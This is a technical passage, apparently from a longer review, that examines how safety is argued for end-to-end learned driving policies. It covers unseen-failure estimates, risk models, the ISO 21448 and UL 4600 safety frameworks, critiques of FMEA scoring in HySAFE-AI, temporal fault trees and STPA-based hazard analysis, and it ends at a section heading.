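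A learned policy may need more than one example of a condition. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing approach from conditions with no examples to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. Under this measure, a low sun behind a signal could still be a blind spot for a policy with two images of it in its training data.

None of these estimates measures harm. The 15 per cent of events with new causes might account for 1 per cent of the expected injuries or most of them. The estimates also concern events on the road, whereas capture-recapture methods use the overlap between separately made hazard lists to estimate how many hazards are missing from them.

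### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that rare conditions may together account for most of the risk even though each contributes almost nothing. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) apply this argument to the usual practice of finding triggering conditions and fixing them one by one. They write that if the distribution of these conditions has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any manufacturer can afford.

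Two imaginary policies, each with one dangerous event per million kilometres, illustrate the argument. The first policy has 10 triggering conditions, and each causes an event once in 10 million kilometres. The second has 10,000, and each causes an event once in 10 billion kilometres. Both fleets drive 100 million kilometres and record about 100 events. In the first fleet, each condition causes about ten events, so the engineers find all the conditions and can remove nearly the whole risk. In the second fleet, the events come from about 100 different conditions, nearly all of which appear only once. Fixing all of these perfectly would remove about 1 per cent of the risk.

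A maker could tell the two cases apart from its own records. In the first, almost no type appears only once, and the Good-Turing estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 99 of the 100 events are the only ones of their type, and the estimate is 99 per cent. Without such data, the maker cannot tell which case it is in. Li and colleagues prove that, when the possible outputs are countable, the chance of a new failure eventually falls to zero. But they note that no one can set a useful limit on that chance before collecting data, because for any amount of testing, some distribution has a tail heavy enough to keep the chance near 1.

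Koopman and Wagner present the heavy tail as a possibility, and the evidence for it in driving is mostly indirect. The number of possible conditions is enormous, as the earlier example of ten million static scenes showed, so a heavy tail of *scenes* is likely. But the argument depends on a heavy tail of *failures*. A policy that brakes for any solid object in its lane handles a horse, a sofa and a fallen tree without anyone having listed them, so thousands of rare scenes may create no rare failures. Or they may all expose the same weakness, in which case one fix would cover them.

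Repair also makes the tail heavier, because engineers find and remove the most frequent causes first, leaving increasingly rare ones. The estimate of unseen types may then rise while the car becomes safer. Suppose one common fault caused 200 of the 400 events above, and engineers eliminate it. The next comparable test produces about 200 events, still with some 60 types seen once, so the estimate doubles to 30 per cent. The number of new types per kilometre has not changed, which makes it the better figure to track for deployment decisions.

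### Which rare failures matter most

Some failures are known but so rare that testers have hardly any data on them. Researchers at City, University of London, and Intel built two probabilistic models to find out which of these matter most. In both models, an accident requires a hazardous road state, such as a car braking close ahead, and a failure to deal with it. The system may fail to perceive the danger, or it may fail to respond to it correctly. The researchers call the part that chooses the response, including any safety monitor, the driving policy. "Response" is a clearer name for it here because an end-to-end policy also covers perception.

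The 2022 model uses traffic from drone recordings of German motorways, restricted to speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. A road state counts as hazardous if a collision could follow within five seconds under set assumptions about acceleration and braking. The model uses a rate of 197.4 hazardous states per hour, or about one every 18 seconds. The 2025 model covers multi-lane roads with junctions, at up to 80 km/h, and distinguishes serious accidents from minor ones by whether the car is moving faster than 15 metres per second. Both models follow a car for 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of nonstop driving.

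The failure rates in the table are assumptions that the researchers varied to see their effect.

| Model | Assumed failure | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Perception overlooks 1 hazardous state in 10,000 | Almost 2% |
| 2022 | Perception overlooks 1 in 2,000 | About 8% |
| 2022 | Response fails in 1 correctly perceived state in 1,000,000 | Over 80% |
| 2025 | Perception overlooks 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% serious, 0.12% minor |
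| 2025 | Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000 | About a tenth of the figures above |
| 2025 | Response fails at a rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1.2% serious, just over 2% minor |
| 2025 | Response fails at a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> | Well below 1% |

In the 2022 results, the response fails a hundred times less often than perception but causes far more accidents, because the model assumes that a perception failure rarely leads to an accident and a response failure always does. In 9,100 hours the car meets up to 1.8 million hazardous states. Perception overlooks up to 180 of them, but Popov and colleagues assume that only about one overlooked state in 9,000 ends in an accident, because the car usually notices the danger a moment later or the danger passes. The expected number of accidents from overlooked states is therefore about 0.02. The response has to work in nearly all of the 1.8 million states.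 If it fails once in a million, the expected number of accidents is 1.8, and the chance of at least one is 83 per cent.

The model's sensitivity to the response depends heavily on the assumption that overlooked dangers are nearly always harmless. If one overlooked danger in 100 led to an accident, perception errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause as many accidents as response failures at 1 in a million.

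The 2025 comparison needs similar care. Popov and colleagues put accidents from response failures two orders of magnitude above those from perception failures, comparing the worst case of each. But their figures for serious accidents are 0.012 for response failures and 0.001 for perception failures, a factor of 12, and for minor accidents the factor is about 17. They also acknowledge that the two settings are different kinds of quantity, since perception failure is set as a probability for each hazardous state and response failure as a rate over time. The ranking is more convincing in their last set of experiments, which combined both kinds of failure. In those experiments, the rate at which the response failed after correct and timely perception dominated the result. Raising the response failure rate after a late detection as high as 10<sup>−3</sup> barely changed the result, because perception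 and response then had to fail on the same occasion.

Engineers may be unable to separate the two settings in a monolithic policy, in which case they can only measure how often it plans a wrong path in a hazardous state. In the 2022 model, if the policy planned an accident-causing path in one of every million such states, there would be about two accidents in 10,000 hours. That is 20 times the German benchmark for human drivers that the researchers use, which is one severe accident in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the benchmark takes 300,000 hours of driving without a severe accident, and using the model does not reduce that number.

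The models also include only hazardous states that call for braking, so they omit kinds of danger that nobody thought of. Popov and colleagues explain that predictions from such a model would have wider error margins than a direct count of accidents over the same amount of driving. Such a model is useful earlier, when designers must decide how reliable each part has to be and where more data would help most.

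### What the standards accept

Standards for automated driving do not require proof that no unknown hazards remain. ISO 21448, the standard for the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), addresses this most directly. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun behind a signal, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 divides all driving scenarios into four areas, illustrated here again with the red light.

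| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the signal at dusk, which the policy reads correctly in tests | Area 2: low sun behind the signal, which makes the policy drive on |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a scene nobody has considered, which the policy would handle | Area 3: a scene nobody has considered, in which the policy would drive on |

Engineers reduce area 2 by improving the system or restricting its operational design domain. They search area 3 with road tests, simulation and analysis, and each hazardous scenario they find moves to area 2, where they can address it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes this as a process that should shrink both areas with every iteration. It also describes the difficulty of estimating the risk from a triggering condition. Engineers need to know how often the condition occurs, and they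 need new methods to extract this from crash data, weather records and maintenance reports. The conditions also depend on one another, as rain and poor light do, so multiplying their separate frequencies can misstate how often they occur together.

The maker can never verify that area 3 is empty, so it has to decide when the area is small enough. It sets an *acceptance criterion*, which defines the level of risk it considers reasonable. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that the criterion may be a number, such as a maximum of incidents per hour, or a qualitative statement, and that it depends on how much risk the organisation will tolerate. A *validation target* specifies the evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion. For the German benchmark of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, the target could be 300,000 hours without one.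 The maker openly accepts the risk that remains, called the *residual risk*. The target covers the total risk from known and unknown causes, so a maker can meet it without identifying what is left in area 3. The weakness, as with all mileage evidence, is that a retrained policy needs its own evidence.

Three newer documents fill in parts of the process, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the quality and coverage of training and test data and the monitoring of the AI while it runs. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, applies to systems that do all of the driving under at least some conditions. It extends safety work into the years after launch, with field monitoring and incident handling.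 Both specifications rank below a full international standard.

The third is UL 4600, an American standard published in 2020 for the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. According to Wagner and Carlan, UL 4600 lists matters that engineers might have overlooked and requires them to monitor whether the argument stays true in operation. They do this with *safety performance indicators*, measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the argument may be false. For example, if the safety case assumes that the policy misses fewer than one red signal in a million, the maker has to count the fleet's misses. If the misses exceed that rate, the maker may ground the fleet while looking for the cause.

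Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, a company that advises makers on such arguments. Their framework explicitly permits deployment before anyone has conclusive accident data. It relies on sound engineering, validation, a good safety culture and feedback from the road, an approach that Koopman and Wagner call *positive trust balance*. This is a reasonable answer to the mileage problem, since no maker can collect hundreds of millions of miles without putting cars on the road. But early passengers and other road users bear part of the uncertainty, and the approach works only if the maker responds to the indicators.

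Regulators are moving towards the same kind of argument. A European Union regulation has set rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, including guidance on deriving test scenarios from the operational design domain. WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, scheduled the adoption of a broader regulation on automated driving systems for June 2026. It would combine a safety case and an audit of the maker's safety management with physical tests and monitoring in service. Under the UN agreement on vehicle approval, it can take effect no earlier than six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so on that schedule it could not be in force before the end of 2026. Until then, the narrower UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, remains the main UN instrument for self-driving cars.

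### Writing down the remaining doubt

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the company Wayve, show what a safety case for an end-to-end driver might look like, using Wayve's AV2.0 as their example. They describe AV2.0 as a single neural network that performs all driving tasks. Their method, Assurance 2.0, records objections, called *defeaters*, in the safety case along with claims and evidence. The engineers must either answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as residual risk.

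The case study includes the claim that the requirements for the operational design domain are complete and correct. A reviewer could enter the defeater "the requirements do not mention a low sun behind a signal". The engineers might answer it by adding the requirement, testing the policy in such conditions and attaching the results, or they might exclude the hours around sunset from the domain. If tests show that the policy still misses a few signals, they would record the remaining rate of missed signals as a residual risk and say why they accept it. This example is invented, since Chen and colleagues explain how defeaters work but do not follow one through these steps.

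The framework is meant to make the argument complete. It divides the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, into requirements, testing and operation after launch. These contain 15 stages of work, such as test planning and incident handling. Each stage has ten parts. Five cover people, tools, methods, materials and the organisation, and the other five check the quality of the evidence for each. This gives at least 150 sub-arguments, for which the researchers provide spreadsheets.

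This kind of completeness covers the maker's activities. It ensures that someone asks whether the test manager is qualified and whether the data meet the requirements, but it does not produce the objection about low sun. A reviewer has to think of that, or an engineer has to find it on the road or in a hazard analysis. Much of the evidence in the case study also concerns process. For example, the safety case contains the testers' CVs and a report on their competence to support the claim that suitable people ran the tests.

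Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measures are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence, and leave better ones to future work. A reader of the safety case could therefore see which doubts the engineers had accepted, but could not combine them into a probability. Good-Turing estimates could supply one of the missing numbers if the manufacturer also recorded how it classified the events.

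## Failure modes and fault trees applied to an end-to-end driver

In HySAFE-AI, Pitale and colleagues apply FMEA and fault trees to an end-to-end driver, part by part, despite their objections to both methods. The analysis is short enough to check row by row, and its weaknesses could easily appear in a maker's own FMEA of a learned driver.

### A driver assembled on paper

The analyzed design combines parts of two published models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. Wayve's GAIA-2 generates driving video for several cameras at once, while GenAD predicts video of the road ahead and can also plan a path. Pitale and colleagues report no test drives of the combined design, so their tables list expected rather than observed failures.

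An encoder first compresses the camera frames, by a factor of 32 in space and 8 in time, into a latent representation. A denoiser then predicts how the scene will develop. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the encoded frames, the car's actions and text instructions. Its backbone is a U-Net, a network that extracts features at several scales, and a mechanism called causal temporal attention relates each moment to earlier ones. A decoder can turn the prediction into video. A small planning network takes features from the encoder and the U-Net and outputs the car's path as a few waypoints, for example six.

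Engineers may fit such a model into a car's computer by storing its numbers with fewer bits, a technique called *quantization*. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, while a 4-bit number has only 16. With 4 bits, values between 0 and 1 are stored in steps of about 0.07, so smaller differences, such as those that mark a faint road edge, can disappear.

An analyst needs to know the design in about this much detail, and Pitale and colleagues' method requires such access. An outside assessor who has only the finished car could not repeat the analysis.

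### Eight failure modes

FMEA teams often work with guidewords such as "incorrect value" or "missing value" and consider what each would mean for the part in question. Pitale and colleagues match these guidewords to general failure modes of AI systems and describe how each would appear in traffic. They match "incorrect value" to hallucination, such as a phantom pedestrian, and "missing value" to stale training data, such as data that leaves a policy with no experience of e-scooters. They classify wrong predictions of motion, which they call temporal reasoning failures, under "incorrect value" or "timing". Quantization can fall under "incorrect value" or "missing value" because rounding may invent an object or hide a road edge.

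The table gives their eight rows, with the scores in the order severity, occurrence, detection.

| Part and failure | Risk priority number before | Measure credited | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized denoiser: phantom obstacles | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Quantization-aware policy monitor | 63 |
| Temporal attention: wrong motion predicted in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Trajectory consistency checks | 63 |
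| Training data: new road users missing | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | Active-learning pipeline | 54 |
| Denoiser: invented objects | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 | Uncertainty estimates | 54 |
| Quantized U-Net: road edges missed in unusual light | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Quantization-aware training | 50 |
| Planner: physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Safety value function | 50 |
| Text input: command misunderstood | 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 | Learned verifier | 50 |
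| Training data: wrong labels or calibration | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | Data sanitization | 40 |

The list is not exhaustive. It has no separate row for the encoder, although all camera data passes through the encoder, and no row for a missed red signal.

The link from a failure to the car's behaviour is sometimes missing too. The fourth row concerns phantom pedestrians in the predicted images, but the planner uses features rather than finished images, so a phantom may not affect the path. To complete the row, an analyst would have to check whether those features contain the same error.

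### How 252 becomes 63

In the first row, Pitale and colleagues set severity at 9 because a phantom obstacle may trigger an emergency manoeuvre and cause a severe accident. They set occurrence at 7 because inputs unlike the training data often cause trouble, and detection at 4 because rounding errors can produce plausible objects. The product is 252. They then add a policy monitor calibrated for quantization and lower only the detection score, to 1, which reduces the product to 63.

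Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are expert judgement, and two of these three are doubtful even on their own reasoning. They justify one score by citing unfamiliar inputs, but those are the listed cause of the fourth row, while the listed cause of the first is the limited range of the rounded numbers. They also call detection challenging but score it 4, which is in the easier half of a scale on which 10 is hardest. A detection score of 8 would have doubled the risk priority number to 504.

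In all the other rows, detection also falls to 1 while severity and occurrence stay the same. The proportional reduction in each row's risk priority number therefore depends only on its starting detection score. This is three quarters for a row that started at 4 and half for a row that started at 2. After mitigation, the rows are ranked by severity times occurrence.

A detection score of 1 is the best on the scale, so it needs strong evidence. HySAFE-AI does not test any monitor or report a detection rate or precision for one. The drop from 252 to 63 is what its developers hope a monitor will achieve. It could serve as a requirement for the monitor, but it does not show that the risk has fallen.

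The table after mitigation still has the same eight rows, although the design has gained a policy monitor, a safety evaluator and an arbitrator that selects the path, all of which can fail. A real pedestrian in an unusual costume may look as unfamiliar to the monitor as a phantom does. If the monitor then rejects the path that brakes for the pedestrian, it creates a hazard that the original design did not have.

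### Prevention scored as detection

The measure against stale training data is an active-learning pipeline, which collects difficult cases from driving, adds them to the training data and sends an updated model to the cars. If a policy fails to give way to a new type of e-scooter, the pipeline may use the recording to improve the model that arrives a month later, but it does not detect the failure in time to help the rider. The software that picks out difficult cases could act as a monitor if it ran in the car and triggered a response, but Pitale and colleagues do not describe this use.

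The pipeline can make the failure rarer in later versions, which should lower the occurrence score. If occurrence fell from 6 to 3 and detection stayed at 4, the risk priority number would be 108, twice the figure in the table. Quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training, also prevents failures. Data sanitization detects bad labels and calibration errors, but only before training. Three of the eight improvements therefore come from measures that detect nothing during a drive.

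Design FMEA allows a team to take credit for checks during development, but HySAFE-AI uses a single column for these checks and for monitors in the moving car. A reader therefore cannot tell from a score of 1 whether anything protects the passengers on the road.

### The objection to multiplying scores

Even with better evidence for each score, multiplying the scores would be a problem because they are *ordinal*, meaning that they give an order without distances. Severity 10 is worse than severity 9, but the scale does not define how much worse. An engineer could relabel the worst severity class as 15 without changing the order. After mitigation, the row on physically impossible manoeuvres would then score 15 × 5 = 75 instead of 50 and rank above phantom obstacles, which score 63. So the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of labels.

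The numbers also look more precise than they are. Three scores from 1 to 10 can be combined in a thousand ways but give only 120 different products, and the difference between 162 and 150 has no defined meaning. The numbers are meant for prioritizing work, so they cannot support a claim that a measure has removed three quarters of the risk.

The car industry responded with the *action priority*, which VDA and the American industry group AIAG introduced in their 2019 *FMEA Handbook*. The team looks up the three scores in a table instead of multiplying them. The table assigns high, medium or low priority and gives most weight to severity. For a severity of 9 or 10, an occurrence of 6 or 7 means high priority whatever the detection score. An occurrence of 4 or 5 also means high priority, unless detection is 1, which makes the priority medium.

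This table gives all eight rows of the HySAFE-AI scores high priority before mitigation. After mitigation, the four rows with severity 9 are still high and the other four are medium. This is only a rough comparison, because Pitale and colleagues may not have scored by the handbook's criteria. A measure that cuts the highest risk priority number by 75 per cent would therefore leave that row's action priority unchanged. The lookup table avoids the arithmetic problem, but it depends on the same expert scores and does not rank rows that share a priority.

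### Rating a monitor in service

FMEA-MSR, the supplement for monitoring and system response, avoids confusing prevention with detection because the team rates how often a malfunction occurs in service separately from how well the car can monitor it. An active-learning pipeline could improve a later model's frequency rating but would not affect the monitoring rating.

The supplement also changes how the analysis treats a successful response. VDA's version links a malfunction to the failure effect that follows when the car detects it and reacts, which may be less severe than the original effect. For example, a phantom obstacle might lead to emergency braking at motorway speed if there is no monitor, but only to gentle slowing if the car detects the error in time. HySAFE-AI keeps severity at 9 in both cases, so it does not distinguish an alarm that leads to a safe response from one that comes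 too late.

According to VDA, the supplement covers only known operating states and does not make malfunctions less likely. It requires evidence that the safeguards work, but quantitative evidence only where this is available, so a team could still give an untested monitor a good rating. For electronic hardware, engineers can use a stricter method, FMEDA, to determine the *diagnostic coverage*, a measure of how reliably a mechanism detects each failure. For software, VDA says, they often have to rely on assumptions or experience.

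VDA also describes design review based on failure mode, which may suit retrained policies. The team examines a specific design change and rates its possible effects as high, medium or low, generally without estimating occurrence, so it doesn't have to guess an unknown frequency. But the method gives less attention to long-term risks that build up over many small changes, which is a concern for a policy retrained every month.

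### From single-point to multiple-point failures

In a conventional fault tree, an analyst would draw an end-to-end policy as a single node. Pitale and colleagues expand that node with branches for errors in the latent representation and for wrong motion predictions. Some of these are *single-point failures*, which can cause the top event without any other failure, as low sun can in the red-light example.

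The mitigated tree adds the policy monitor, which estimates how reliable the network's plan is, and the safety evaluator, which checks the path against rules and physics. A path has to pass both. An unsafe path caused by a hallucination now reaches the road only if the policy monitor and the safety evaluator both fail to reject it, so the minimal cut set grows from one event to three. Its probability is

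*P*(*H*) × *P*(*M* | *H*) × *P*(*E* | *H* and *M*),

where *H* is a hallucination that produces an unsafe path, *M* is a miss by the policy monitor and *E* is a miss by the safety evaluator. The vertical bar means "given that". An analyst may replace the last two terms with the overall miss rates of the two checks only if the checks fail independently of the hallucination and of each other.

How plausible this is depends on the failure. The evaluator can reject a 90-degree turn at motorway speed using only the laws of motion, so an error in the camera image need not affect that check. To reject a path that hits a pedestrian, it needs the pedestrian's position. If that position comes from the same cameras or latent representation that the planner uses, one error can make both fail. A learned monitor trained on the same wrong labels as the policy may also make the same mistakes.

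VDA recommends a separate common-cause analysis for such questions. The team lists everything the safeguards share, including sensors, power supply, communication links, software libraries and development tools. It then works through scenarios, such as a shared sensor delivering faulty data, and checks whether the redundancy still works. Pitale and colleagues report no such analysis. Their arbitrator would belong on the list because every path goes through it.

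The mitigated tree shows which failures have to coincide, but not how often they do. VDA considers fault trees for software useful mainly for this kind of qualitative result.

### Adding time to the fault tree

An ordinary fault tree treats an event such as "the policy overlooks the vehicle ahead" as either true or false. However, a perception system that processes ten images a second can overlook a vehicle in one of them without consequence, whereas twenty misses in a row may cause a crash. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) presents a method that accounts for this difference. Earlier methods, such as the dynamic fault trees from 1992 and temporal fault trees from 2002 that the paper cites, added special gates for the order and timing of events. In MoSAFE, the nodes themselves describe sequences of errors, such as "at least 19 missed detections in 150 images".

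In the worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Braking steadily at 1 metre per second squared, the car stops after 15 seconds, 5 metres short of the vehicle. The model divides this time into 150 steps. If the braking is interrupted, the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, up to its original speed. When the interruption ends, it brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 metres per second squared.

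Suppose the interruption begins when the car has slowed to a speed *v*. The vehicle ahead is then *v*²/2 + 5 metres away. During an interruption of *t* seconds the car covers *vt* + *t*²/2 metres and reaches the speed *v* + *t*, from which it needs another (*v* + *t*)²/16 metres to stop. It just touches the vehicle if

*v*²/2 + 5 = *vt* + *t*²/2 + (*v* + *t*)²/16.

The shortest interruption that satisfies this equation lasts 1.97 seconds, the same figure Czarnecki and Kuwajima give. It begins near the end of the approach, at about 2.5 metres per second. They also rely on a theorem that a single interruption can always do at least as much harm as several with the same total length. Therefore, in the model, no collision can occur if braking fails in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps.

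A weaker error can last much longer without causing harm. If the car brakes 14 per cent less than required throughout the approach, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the planner keeps recalculating the braking it needs. Even with half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres. An FMEA row with the guideword "value too low" would not distinguish a long partial failure from a short complete one.

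Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backwards through the software from the hazardous braking pattern. For each part, they look for the *weakest precondition*, the set of all input errors that would produce the hazardous output. Their planner does not brake in any step without a tracked vehicle, so the pattern stays the same at the planner's input. The tracker keeps a vehicle on its list for several images after the detector loses it, so it can remove errors but never adds any. The exact precondition is hard to calculate here, so they use a larger set that is certain to contain it, namely all sequences with at least 19 missed detections. This set also includes harmless sequences, such as isolated misses that the tracker bridges.

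The derivation stops at the detector because it is a neural network. Engineers instead test how often the hazardous pattern occurs in different conditions, such as types of vehicle, road and weather. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this makes it unnecessary to identify every triggering condition, which ISO 21448 asks for and which may be impossible anyway. Their approach tolerates unknown causes if they occur about as often in the tests as in real driving, but it cannot reveal a cause that is absent from the test data.

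### Checking the braking model

Czarnecki and Kuwajima fitted the model to the software of a research car and tested it in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that the car could safely miss the vehicle in up to 16 images, including 9 that the tracker would bridge. They then suppressed the vehicle in 23 to 27 consecutive images at the moment the model identified as most dangerous, running each number 100 times. No runs ended in a collision at 23 missed images, 17 per cent did at 24, and all did at 27. The model underestimated how many images the car could safely miss, mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate harder during the interruption than it did.

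This car stops within 56 images, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 images. That threshold comes from the simulator, where 100 runs with 23 misses produced no collisions. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The model guarantees safety only up to 16 misses.

Engineers have to measure the probability of the whole pattern, because the average miss rate alone does not determine it. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 5 per cent of all images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in at least 24 of 56 images is about 5 in 10<sup>17</sup>. If all the misses instead come from glare that hides the vehicle throughout one approach in twenty, the average miss rate is still 5 per cent, but the dangerous pattern occurs in 5 per cent of approaches.

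Czarnecki and Kuwajima also extend the tree to a second kind of error, an underestimate of the car's own speed. Since either error can cause hazardous braking, they add the two probabilities. They assume the errors are independent, but the sum at an OR gate is an upper limit even if they are not. The AND gates in HySAFE-AI give no such limit, because multiplying the separate probabilities can greatly understate the risk if the failures tend to coincide. For redundant parts, Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore require an explicit model of simultaneous failure.

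They do not claim that the whole method works for end-to-end driving. Tracing errors backwards requires interpretable interfaces, and in systems made mainly of neural networks, some or all of the interfaces are latent representations. They say this also applies to recent modular designs. The vehicle-level analysis does carry over, because engineers can count the steps in which an end-to-end policy fails to brake without knowing why it fails. But the 1.97-second limit assumes that the car brakes correctly, and at full strength if necessary, as soon as the interruption ends. The planner's rules ensure this in the braking case, but engineers would have to test it separately for a learned policy.

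## Control-loop hazard analysis applied to an end-to-end driver

Unlike FMEA and fault trees, STPA starts from controllers, actions and feedback, which also exist outside the car. For example, a developer who chooses the training scenes controls, in a loose sense, what the finished policy will be able to do. Kou and colleagues, at Jilin University and Heriot-Watt University, base their method, UniSTPA, on this idea. It applies STPA to development as well as driving on the road, and to the policy's named modules as well as the policy as a whole.

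Kou and colleagues analyse Navigate on Autopilot, a motorway function that uses a modular end-to-end policy to steer, accelerate and brake. It is a Level 3 function, so the car drives itself inside its operational design domain but a human must take over when prompted. They report no test drives or simulations, so everything in the case study comes from reasoning about the design.

### Four losses and six hazards

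The four losses are injury to anyone in the car or on the road, collision damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and a loss of users' trust. The last two are not safety losses in themselves, but Kou and colleagues include them because violations can precede serious accidents and a loss of trust can lead to misuse. The list omits damage to other people's property, which is among the sample losses in the *STPA Handbook*. If the car cuts in front of a lorry and the lorry swerves into the barrier without injuring anyone, the wrecked lorry counts only as a disruption.

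The table shows how many of the listed unsafe control actions Kou and colleagues link to each of the six hazards. The last column counts the actions they trace to causes and requirements. One action can appear under several hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe control actions listed | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane position | 4 | 2 |
| Unsafe distance to other road users | 8 | 5 |
| Unreasonable path | 6 | 3 |
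| Driving outside the operational design domain | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong response to traffic signals | 1 | 0 |
| No safe transfer of control when the system degrades | 1 | 1 |

The only action linked to traffic signals is marking temporary roadworks speed limits incompletely on the map. Kou and colleagues do not pursue it, so no requirement traces back to that hazard. The word "unreasonable" in the third hazard is also too vague to test a path against.

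### Fourteen unsafe control actions

UniSTPA divides the life of the policy into five stages and looks for unsafe control actions in each.

| Stage | What happens | Example of an unsafe control action | Listed | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Developers define the roads, traffic and conditions for training | They leave out weaving traffic at ramps | 2 | 1 |
| Data preparation | Software combines sensor and map data | It fails to resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed | 3 | 1 |
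| Closed-loop training | The modules learn in a simulated environment | Perception learns to detect small obstacles poorly | 4 | 2 |
| Verification | An evaluator scores planned paths and a validator accepts or rejects them | The validator misses conflicts in dense traffic | 2 | 1 |
| Deployment | The finished policy drives the car | The car does not prompt the driver to take over | 3 | 1 |

The six actions in the last column lead to 20 causal scenarios and 17 requirements. Kou and colleagues say they lacked space to list all unsafe control actions, so they chose representative ones.

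Of the 14 actions, four are not provided, eight are provided improperly and two are mistimed. None is stopped too soon or applied too long, although a takeover prompt, for example, could stop before the driver has reacted.

More surprisingly, no entry describes the policy giving a wrong steering or braking command in a particular traffic situation. The closest entry is a long delay in carrying out an emergency manoeuvre. Several entries look more like causes of unsafe control actions than the actions themselves. In ordinary STPA, for example, the unsafe control action would be that the policy commands no braking while debris lies ahead, and poor detection of small obstacles would be one possible cause.

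### From a missing prompt to four requirements

Suppose the car enters dense fog, which is outside its domain, at 120 km/h and does not prompt the driver to take over. Kou and colleagues link this unsafe control action to two hazards, driving outside the domain and failing to transfer control safely, and through these to all four losses. They then give four causal scenarios, each with its own requirement.

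| Causal scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The domain monitor is not sensitive enough to sudden changes in the surroundings | Highly sensitive monitoring of the domain boundary, with prediction of changing conditions |
| Messages from the monitor to the driver interface take too long | Fast transmission of safety-critical information, with checks on its quality |
| The thresholds for requesting a takeover are badly set | Takeover decisions in several levels, based on the remaining margin to the boundary |
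| The prompt is not noticeable enough at high speed | Design standards for prompts that use several channels, such as sound and vibration |

Each line is plausible. For instance, at this speed the car travels another 33 metres into the fog for every second the message is delayed.

Only one scenario in the table clearly fits the unsafe control action, which Kou and colleagues define as a failure to prompt the driver "upon detecting ODD boundary breaches". In that scenario, the car detects the fog but does not prompt the driver because a threshold is badly set. In the first scenario the car may never detect the breach, in the second the prompt comes late, and in the fourth it comes on time but the driver does not notice it. It would be better to define the action by the true state of the road, "when the car has left its domain", and to give the late prompt its own entry.

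Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a stricter way to organise scenario building, which some users had told him "feels ad-hoc". He sorts scenarios into four classes. In the first two, the controller receives correct information but acts wrongly, or it receives wrong information. In the other two, the controller acts correctly, but its command gets lost on the way or does not have the intended effect. A reviewer can then check for classes with no scenarios.

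The takeover chain can supply a cause for every class if we treat the driver as the controlled process. The bad threshold belongs to the first class, the insensitive monitor to the second and the unnoticed prompt to the fourth. The slow message belongs to the third, provided that the monitor makes the decision and the interface only passes it on. But as with the four types of unsafe control action, filling every class does not make the list of causes complete.

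The requirements contain no numbers, so a tester could not say whether a given car meets them. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) where a limit is unknown, which at least shows that a number is missing. The number matters here because a more sensitive monitor will probably also give the driver more unnecessary prompts. These prompts reduce users' trust, and loss of trust is one of the four losses the analysis is meant to prevent.

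Nothing in this chain requires an end-to-end policy. The same four scenarios would apply to any Level 3 car, so they cannot show that learned drivers need a special form of STPA.

### Tunnel entrances missing from the training scenes

In another entry, developers choose lighting conditions for the training scenes but leave out the strong contrast at tunnel entrances and exits. The controller here is a person, and the mistake may happen a year before anyone drives the car. Kou and colleagues link the omission to wrong lane position and to driving outside the domain, but give no causal scenarios or requirements for it.

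The developers might compile their scenes from recordings of open motorways in daylight. When a car with the finished policy enters a tunnel on a bright day, the camera image turns almost black for half a second and the car drifts out of its lane. The verification tests should have alerted the developers to the missing scenes. But if the testers used the same library, the policy passed every test because tunnels were missing from both the training and the tests. Requiring testers to obtain their scenes from a different source would be useful.

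This kind of unsafe control action is also harder to monitor on the road. A car can record whether it has left its domain and whether it prompted the driver, but it cannot directly detect that a scene was missing from the training data. At best, it can detect that the current image looks unfamiliar.

Analyzing training data also produces far more possible entries. A takeover prompt passes through a handful of components, which an analyst can check one by one, whereas "not provided" applies to every scene that the developers left out of the data. The list includes tunnel entrances because somebody thought of them. UniSTPA extends STPA to the choice of training data, so it has to deal with the enormous number of driving situations.

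### Would ordinary STPA have missed them?

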